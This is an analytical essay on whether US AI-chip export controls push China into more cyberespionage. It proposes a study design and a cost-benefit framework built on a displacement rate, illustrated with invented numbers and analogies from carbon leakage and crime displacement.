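Nobody appears to have published a study of whether Chinese state hacking grew faster after the chip controls than before them, and faster than other states' hacking. The figures people quote instead mostly lack a baseline. Pomeroy (2024), in *Is This the Biggest Industrial Espionage Campaign in History?*, reports that the FBI's counterintelligence cases involving China had risen 1,300% since 2014. That fourteenfold rise averages about 30% a year over ten years, eight of which came before the controls. Only faster growth after 2022 would suggest an effect, and a total for the decade can't show whether growth sped up. The cases also include spying without computers, and their number depends on how many agents the FBI assigns to China.

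The title of a CrowdStrike (2026) announcement makes a stronger claim, that China steals AI capabilities it can't build. CrowdStrike reports that Chinese groups targeted technology companies more than any other industry. This is consistent with a response to the controls, but technology companies would be attractive targets anyway, and CrowdStrike doesn't compare the finding with earlier years or other states. Asia Times argues that cutting China off from advanced chips is likely to motivate more cyberespionage. That prediction is sensible, and it concerns technology theft, which is mostly a way to circumvent the controls.

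The spread of ARTEX in autumn 2026 allows a small comparison between Chinese and North Korean hackers. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that use the tool to speed up work they were already doing, including the Chinese group Salt Typhoon and the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. North Korea was cut off from American chips long before 2022, so no recent change in access can explain why its hackers adopted ARTEX. The simplest explanation is that both countries' hackers adopted it because it works.

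The dates also don't support the displacement claim. Storm-0940's campaign began in September 2026, and Vapor Panda started using ARTEX on October 17, a month before the rule on rented chips. The last major change before that rule loosened restrictions in January 2026, which should have slowed displacement. Hackers may have anticipated the new rule, as the companies that rushed to reserve chips did, but those companies acted only days or weeks before it.

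In December 2026 American officials told The New York Times that they suspected hackers tied to China of using ARTEX to breach several government agencies, including networks that the CIA and FBI use. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that Beijing denies such allegations. If the officials are right, the harm could be very serious. But China had reason to spy on the CIA before it was short of chips, so the choice of target is weak evidence that the shortage led to the suspected breaches.

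### A study that would settle it

The study would count each state's hacking operations in every quarter from about 2015 and compare China with states whose access to chips didn't change. A simple version of the model is:

log(expected operations by state *s* in quarter *t*) = *a*ₛ + *b*ₜ + *d* × *R*ₛₜ

Here *a*ₛ is how much a state usually hacks, and *b*ₜ is the effect of whatever changes hacking by every state in a quarter, such as a new AI tool. *R*ₛₜ is how tight the chip restrictions on the state are, so for China it would rise in October 2022 and October 2023, fall in January 2026 and rise again in November 2026. The coefficient *d* measures how the restrictions affect hacking, which changes by a factor of *e*^*d* for each unit of tightening. A positive *d* means the restrictions increased hacking, zero means they made no difference, and a negative *d* means they weakened hacking by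 more than they encouraged it.

Some invented numbers show why the comparison matters.

| | Operations in the two years before | Operations in the two years after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 40 | 72 | 1.8 times |
| Comparison states | 30 | 48 | 1.6 times |

China's total rose by 32 operations to 72, but it would have reached 64 if it had grown only as fast as the others. The restrictions could therefore explain the other 8 operations, an increase of 12.5%. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 38% fall to slightly more than a doubling, assuming operations occur independently. With counts this small, the study could detect an effect as large as Yoo and Lee's 153%, but confirming a 12.5% increase would take about 26 times as many operations.

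Public lists of incidents are probably too short for this, and they grow when governments and journalists pay more attention to China. Records from security companies would be better, provided the researchers followed the same set of monitored networks throughout. They should date each operation by when the hackers first got in, since victims often find out much later. For the same reason, they would have to wait a year or two before judging the effect of the November 2026 rule.

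Choosing the comparison states is difficult. Iran and North Korea have active hackers and had already lost access to American chips by 2022, but other sanctions and conflicts affect what they do. India kept its access, but its hackers have different aims. Russia is a poor choice because it lost access to chips and went to war in the same year. With so few states, the usual margins of error would be unreliable. The researchers could instead repeat the analysis as if the controls had applied to each comparison state in turn, or had begun on other dates, and check whether China's actual result differs clearly from the results of these tests. They should also check that China and the comparison states followed similar trends before 2022.

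The researchers should count thefts of chip and AI technology separately, because those are ways around the restrictions. Displacement would appear as extra attacks on targets such as telephone companies, ministries and power grids, whose secrets don't help China build or replace chips.

Researchers could also separate the two effects of a restriction by comparing operations run by people with those run by AI. If the controls push China towards hacking, its human-run operations should grow faster than other states'. If the controls also weaken its AI, its AI-run operations should grow more slowly, at least those that use Chinese models. Operations that use rented or stolen American accounts would serve as a check, since chip controls shouldn't weaken them.

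## Count displacement in a cost-benefit analysis

A study of hacking before and after the November 2026 rule can't give results for a year or two, but officials have to judge the rule sooner. A cost-benefit analysis lets them use the rough estimates they have. It puts the harm a restriction prevents, the harm it causes and its cost into the same units, then subtracts the last two from the first. Displacement is one of the harms a restriction causes, and an analyst has to count it only once and estimate its size roughly correctly.

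### What assessments of chip controls count

Executive Order 12866 (1993) requires American agencies to assess the costs and benefits of every "significant" rule. The order exempts military and foreign affairs rules, but not rules on exports of non-defence goods, so chip controls aren't automatically exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security states each rule's status near the end of its text. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), for instance, is labelled "not significant". That rule only prolonged the pause on the wider trade blacklist by two months, to January 10, 2027. The rule on rented chips, published ten days later, is a far bigger change, so its status can't be inferred from that label.

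According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on rented chips to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments. The announcement doesn't estimate the rule's cost or the harm it would prevent. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't establish how much diversion the new licences would stop, as opposed to better enforcement of the old ones. Any estimate of the rule's benefit would have to start from that number. The rule took effect before the public could comment on it, but according to Morrison Foerster, BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so people can still ask for an estimate.

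Outside assessments tend to count companies' losses. In 2024 research for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani and colleagues estimated that export controls aimed at Chinese companies had reduced the market value of those companies' American suppliers by about $130 billion. Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026) discusses the implications for industry and for competition with China. Lost sales and competitive position both belong in an assessment, but neither measures extra spying or propaganda by the restricted state, so an analyst who counts only these in effect assumes that displacement is zero.

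### How regulators and climate economists count it

Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis, calls harm of this kind a countervailing risk, meaning a harmful consequence of a rule that isn't already part of its direct cost. The circular's example is stricter fuel-economy standards, which may make light trucks less safe. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 text in November 2023. In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed the budget office to revoke the replacement and reinstate the original, so the 2003 version is the one to use.

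Under that version, analysts should give priority to countervailing risks that could change the ranking of the main options, and should hold them to the same standard of evidence as direct benefits. They may leave out minor or highly speculative risks, which for now probably include displacement into data poisoning. They can't leave out displacement into cyberespionage, because a large enough rise could change whether a restriction's benefits exceed its costs.

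Climate economists call this problem carbon leakage. If one country taxes carbon, a steelworks there may close and a foreign one may burn the coal instead. Economists measure this displacement with the leakage rate, which is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled estimates from 25 studies and found that most rates lay between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%. When the taxing country also charged for the carbon in its imports, the average fell to 6% and some estimates were below zero. Nearly all of these figures come from economic models. Researchers studying actual trade and emissions under the European Union's carbon market have mostly found little leakage.

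Climate economists can calculate a leakage rate by dividing the tonnes of carbon dioxide added elsewhere by the tonnes a policy cuts, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. Fake accounts and data centres have no common unit, so an analyst of chip controls has to convert both into harm before calculating a displacement rate. Much of the disagreement about the result will be about that conversion.

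### What crime research adds

Criminologists have long dealt with displacement, because people suspect that a burglar who meets a new lock will try the house next door. In 2003, Bowers and Johnson devised the weighted displacement quotient to test whether crime moves in this way. It compares three areas: the one with the new measure, the surrounding streets that crime might move to, and a control area far enough away to be unaffected. The quotient is the change in the surrounding streets' crime relative to the control area, divided by the same change for the protected area.

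An invented example shows the arithmetic. A city puts cameras on some streets, while burglary is falling by 10% elsewhere.

| Area | Burglaries before | Burglaries after | Expected without cameras | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets with cameras | 100 | 54 | 90 | −36 |
| Neighbouring streets | 50 | 54 | 45 | +9 |
| Control area | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 0 |

The quotient is 9 ÷ −36, or −0.25. A negative value means displacement. Here the displacement rate is 0.25, so a quarter of the prevented burglaries moved to neighbouring streets. A positive value would mean that crime fell in those streets too, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Without the control area, the calculation would use a fall of 46 and a rise of 4, and the rate would be only 0.09.

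Complete displacement of crime is unusual. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as cameras, locks and street lighting, which contained 574 checks for displacement. They found displacement in 26% of the checks and a diffusion of benefits in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall calculation, less crime generally moved to other places than was prevented. Hesseling's older review of 55 studies found some displacement in 33 and complete displacement in none.

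That is encouraging for supporters of a restriction, with two reservations. First, evaluators mostly look for the same crime a few streets away, so they can miss a burglar who takes up fraud. Moving from chips to hacking is a similar switch. Second, burglars are often opportunists who give up when the easy chance disappears, whereas an intelligence service has a budget, a staff and instructions. That makes it more like the hijackers, whose displacement rate was estimated at about 1.1. A rate above 1 is therefore possible for states, but it should not be treated as the normal case.

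### The formula

The calculation itself is short:

net benefit = harm prevented × (1 − displacement rate) − cost

*Harm prevented* is the harm the restriction still stops after circumvention. The *displacement rate* is, as before, the extra harm in other channels divided by the harm prevented. The extra harm includes retaliation, which has a different motive but would otherwise be left out of the sum. If China bans exports of a metal in response to a chip rule, the damage to American manufacturers is part of the extra harm and must not also be counted as a cost.

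*Cost* covers lost sales, licensing and enforcement. Lost sales are easy to overstate because advanced chips have often been scarce. When they are, a company that can't sell to one buyer sells to another, and the restriction costs it only the difference in profit. The January 2026 rule on chips such as the H200 guards against shortages by requiring exporters to certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that production for China won't take factory capacity from American customers. The loss is much greater for a product made for the restricted market, such as Nvidia's H20. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025. Enforcement may add costs of its own, since the Bureau of Industry and Security has warned countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule that they could face import restrictions.

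Multiplying out the formula gives harm prevented minus extra harm minus cost. This version is safer to use when a restriction prevents very little harm, because the displacement rate can then be high even if the extra harm is small. For example, a rule that prevents 1 unit of harm and causes 2 has an alarming displacement rate of 2, but it matters less than a rule that prevents 100 units and causes 50.

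A restriction breaks even when the displacement rate is 1 − (cost ÷ harm prevented), and any higher rate makes it a net loss. The break-even rate is close to 1 only if the restriction costs almost nothing compared with the harm it prevents. A policy that costs half as much as the harm it prevents has no net benefit once the displacement rate reaches 0.5, so showing that displacement is incomplete is not enough to justify it.

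### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented units, a restriction prevents 30 units of harm, after accounting for circumvention, and costs 10. Without it, influence operations would do 10 units of harm and cyberespionage 20. If the restriction increases harm from influence operations by 10%, that adds 1 unit. The 10% figure is cautious because the starting estimate of displacement into this channel is zero. How much the restriction would increase cyberespionage is an open question.

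| Change in cyberespionage | Extra harm from it | Extra harm in both channels | Displacement rate | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% | −4 | −3 | −0.1 | +23 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | +19 |
| Rises by 95% | 19 | 20 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Rises by 153% | 30.6 | 31.6 | 1.05 | −11.6 |

The first row describes a state whose hackers need the restricted compute, so the restriction weakens them. The last row uses Yoo and Lee's main estimate for states under export sanctions. The break-even point is a rise of 95%, where the displacement rate is two thirds.

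Influence operations hardly affect the outcome. If cyberespionage stayed the same, influence operations would have to triple before the restriction stopped being worthwhile. Most of the public argument about displacement concerns propaganda, but on these numbers, analysts should spend any extra time studying cyberespionage.

The example also shows that the existing estimate is too imprecise to determine whether the restriction is worthwhile. Yoo and Lee's 95% interval runs from a rise of about 19% to a rise of about 436%, which puts the net benefit anywhere from +15 to −68. Their alternative incident database gives a rise of about 96%, which is almost exactly break-even. An analyst could therefore justify either accepting or rejecting the same restriction by choosing which of the paper's results to use.

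### Why 153% is a poor input for China

Yoo and Lee's figure compares states under export sanctions with states under none. China came under export sanctions years before the chip controls, so a new chip rule tightens existing controls. If export sanctions raise espionage by 153%, the 20 units in the example already include that increase and would otherwise be about 8. Adding another 153% would attribute the effect of all the earlier controls to the new rule.

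The new rule could still cause some increase, but we can't tell how much from a yes-or-no measure of sanctions. For a rough estimate, we can assume that the effect, on the study's logarithmic scale, is proportional to the strength of the controls. If the new rule adds a quarter as much pressure as the full step from no sanctions to sanctions, espionage rises by 26% and the net benefit is +13.8. The net benefit falls to zero if the rule adds 72% as much pressure as the full step. That seems like a lot for a rule that closes one gap in four-year-old controls, though an analyst could reasonably give the October 2022 controls a much higher figure.

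Incident counts are also a poor measure of harm. A hacker who reads one official's email for a day and a hacker who steals the plans of a fighter aircraft each count as one incident. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts also did very unequal amounts of harm. A 153% rise in incidents is a 153% rise in harm only if the extra incidents are, on average, as harmful as the earlier ones.

The extra incidents may well be less damaging than average. A competent intelligence service goes after its most valuable targets first, so new effort goes to targets it had previously passed over. If each extra incident did half the average harm, cyberespionage would add 15.3 units instead of 30.6, and the net benefit would be +3.7. The restriction breaks even when extra incidents do 62% of the average harm. But a state angry about a restriction might attack things it used to leave alone, such as power grids, and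 a handful of those incidents could outweigh hundreds of ordinary thefts.

### Double counting and the wrong baseline

Thefts of technology count as circumvention, so an analyst has to remove them from Yoo and Lee's estimate before using it in the displacement rate. The channels can also overlap. When hackers steal a politician's emails and a network of fake accounts publishes them, both the break-in and the publicity contribute to the damage. An analyst can divide the damage between the two channels or assign all of it to one, but shouldn't count the full amount under both.

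Omitting the baseline distorts the result here as much as it did in the burglary example. Suppose cyberespionage goes from 20 to 30 after the restriction, but would have gone to 28 anyway because every state's hackers gained AI tools. The restriction added 2, and the net benefit is +17. Attributing the whole rise to the restriction would give +9. A before-and-after comparison can also understate the harm. If espionage stays at 20 when it would otherwise have fallen to 15, perhaps after a diplomatic agreement, the restriction has added 5 units of harm that the comparison would miss.

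The estimate of harm prevented also needs a baseline, and that baseline changes quickly. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects a costly AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. At that pace, a restriction that made a capability seven times as expensive would delay it by about ten months. The benefit is then only the harm avoided during those months, plus whatever defenders do with the extra time.

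Displaced harm may last longer than the delay a restriction causes. A government that recruits and trains more hackers is unlikely to dismiss them once chips are plentiful again. Suppose the restriction prevents 30 units of harm over its life, costs the equivalent of 10, and adds 5 units of harm from hacking each year. If the hacking team keeps up the extra work for more than four years, the restriction does more harm than good. An analysis that counted displaced harm for only the first year would show a net benefit of 15. Analysts should therefore count benefits and displaced harm over the same period, and make it long enough for the displaced harm to die away.

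### Catastrophes and averages

Supporters of chip controls mostly worry about something rare and very bad, such as an AI-designed weapon or an AI system that nobody can control. Displaced harm is mostly frequent and modest. The formula can add the two only by treating a small chance of disaster as a steady loss.

Suppose the 30 units of prevented harm are really a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do 30,000 units of harm. If cyberespionage rises by 153%, the country accepts a certain loss of 41.6 units (31.6 of extra harm and 10 of cost) to remove that chance. That is more than the 30 units of harm prevented on average, but people also buy fire insurance for more than their average loss, because losing a house is far worse for them than paying premiums for years. A government should keep the restriction if it would accept a certain loss of 1.39 times the average harm from the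 catastrophe to remove the risk. If the catastrophe can't be undone, as with the loss of a large part of the population, accepting an even larger loss may be reasonable.

There is also a good argument against giving catastrophes an extra margin. Nobody can measure a 1 in 1,000 chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance is 1 in 500, the restriction passes easily even with the 153% rise, at +18.4. If it is 1 in 2,000, the result is −26.6. A government that adds an extra margin for catastrophes to a guessed probability can justify almost any restriction. Cyberespionage also carries catastrophic risks, since a spy might steal a dangerous model or gain control of a country's power supply, so it would be wrong to give the extra margin to one side only.

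It is better to report the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe and the increase in spying each year separately before adding them. Officials can then see the tradeoff, and they can disagree about how much a catastrophe matters without having to disagree about how much spying the restriction causes.

### An unmeasured rate is not zero

Leaving displacement out of the calculation may look cautious, but it has the same effect as entering zero. Zero is a defensible estimate for influence operations, because several kinds of evidence support it, but much less so for hacking, where nobody has done the necessary study. BIS's reasoning implies a negative rate, which needs evidence as much as a positive rate does.

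Circular A-4 offers threshold analysis for effects that nobody can quantify. The analyst works out how large the effect would have to be to bring the net benefit to zero, then judges whether an effect that large is plausible. In the example, the threshold is a 95% rise in cyberespionage. Evidence from past sanctions suggested a rise of between 0% and 153%, with the lower half of that range, up to about 76%, more likely. That entire half is below the threshold. The analyst can therefore report, without knowing the actual rise, that the restriction has a positive net benefit at the more likely values but not at some of the less likely ones.

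A threshold analysis is only as reliable as the other numbers in it. If the restriction prevented 20 units of harm instead of 30, the threshold would drop to a 45% rise in cyberespionage, well inside the believable range. If it prevented less than 11, it would fail even with no rise in cyberespionage, because it costs 10 and influence operations add 1 unit of harm. Estimates of smuggling vary so widely that uncertainty about circumvention could easily matter more than uncertainty about displacement.

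### Dropping the restriction

A negative result doesn't by itself mean that a government should drop a restriction. In *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, Baldwin separates two questions that are often confused, whether sanctions work and whether a government should use them. The second depends on the government's alternatives and their drawbacks. A policy that works poorly may still be the best one available. Baldwin complained that very few studies compared sanctions with the alternatives, and the complaint applies well to the debate over chip controls, in which one side lists their benefits and the other lists their side effects.

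Never imposing the restriction gives a net benefit of zero. Repealing it later may give a negative net benefit, because the benefits stop at once but the displaced harm may continue. In the case where cyberespionage has risen by 153%, keeping the restriction gives −11.6, while repealing it gives −15.8 if half of the extra harm persists. Repeal is better only if less than 37% of the extra harm persists. If more than that persists, the government should keep the restriction, even though never imposing it would have been better.

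Baldwin also cites a rule from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. When comparing a cheap option that has small results with an expensive one that has large results, an analyst should add whatever the saved resources could buy to the cheap option. If dropping the restriction freed 10 units for security, and that security prevented more than 29 units of harm, the result would beat the restriction's +19 when cyberespionage doesn't change. But chip controls only partly fit the rule, because most of their cost falls on companies as lost sales. A government that dropped them wouldn't free 10 units in its own budget, so it would have to raise the money for security separately, mostly through taxes.

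### Narrowing it

Governments adjust chip controls far more often than they abandon them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, eased its rules on H200-class chips in January 2026, and even its stricter November rule included exemptions.

Suppose a narrower version of the restriction in the example prevents 20 units of harm instead of 30, costs 4 instead of 10, and changes harm through other channels by half as much. If neither version changes cyberespionage, the narrower one has a net benefit of 15.5 units, compared with 19 for the full restriction. If the full restriction would raise cyberespionage by 153%, the narrower one has a net benefit of 0.2 units, compared with −11.6. The narrower version is better when the full restriction would cause more than 8 units of extra harm through other channels, which corresponds to a rise in cyberespionage of more than 35%.

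This result depends mostly on the assumption that displacement also halves. That is reasonable if the state moves effort because it is short of chips, since a narrower rule leaves it less short, but doubtful if the state is reacting to the insult of being restricted. A government that has promised "necessary measures" against a rule may take the same measures against two thirds of it. In that case the narrower version comes to −15.6 when cyberespionage rises by 153%, because it loses some of the benefits without reducing the harm. Narrowing the rule is therefore much less effective against retaliation than against displacement caused by a chip shortage.

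A narrow rule also needs regular revision, because a fixed hardware threshold loosens as methods improve. Ball estimates that methods improve by about 400% a year, so the computing a company can rent without a licence today would do about five times as much a year from now.

### Keeping it and paying for defences

The third choice is to keep the restriction as it is and make the cheaper channel less rewarding, just as border carbon charges make it less rewarding to move production abroad. Suppose a defence costs 2 and halves the extra harm in any channel that grows. The full set of choices is then as follows.

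| Choice | Cyberespionage unchanged | Up 153% | Down 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full restriction | +19 | −11.6 | +23 |
| Narrower restriction | +15.5 | +0.2 | +17.5 |
| Full restriction with the defence | +17.5 | +2.2 | +21.5 |

The defence is worthwhile when half of the extra harm exceeds 2 units, so the extra harm has to exceed 4. Influence operations contribute 1 unit, so cyberespionage has to contribute more than 3, which is a rise of more than 15%. The defence also raises the restriction's break-even point from a 95% rise in cyberespionage to a 175% rise.

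Halving the harm is a plausible assumption. The AI defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* came close to it on a simulated business network, though such a network is easier to protect than a ministry with old software and busy staff. With these numbers, the defence beats narrowing in every column, but if it cost 5 instead of 2, narrowing would be better in the first two.

An official who doesn't know which column applies can treat the defence as insurance. If cyberespionage doesn't change, the defence wastes 1.5 units, and if it rises by 153%, the defence saves 13.8. If those are the only two possibilities, the defence is worth buying when the chance of the rise is more than about 1 in 10. The official could instead wait for signs of displacement before buying it, but in hacking those signs tend to come late. Waiting is more reasonable for influence operations, because platforms and researchers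 can see much of the activity as it happens.

Real defences reduce both the extra hacking caused by a restriction and the hacking that would have happened anyway. Suppose the defence halves all cyberespionage for the same cost of 2. Without any restriction, it removes 10 of the original 20 units, for a net benefit of 8. A government should therefore buy it whether or not it restricts chips, and supporters of the restriction can't count those 8 units as a benefit of their policy.

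The defence still changes the case for the restriction, which is worth −11.6 on its own. With a 153% rise, cyberespionage goes from 20 to 50.6, and the defence brings it down to 25.3. The restriction and defence together are worth +11.7, which is 3.7 more than the defence alone, so the restriction is worth having once the defence exists.
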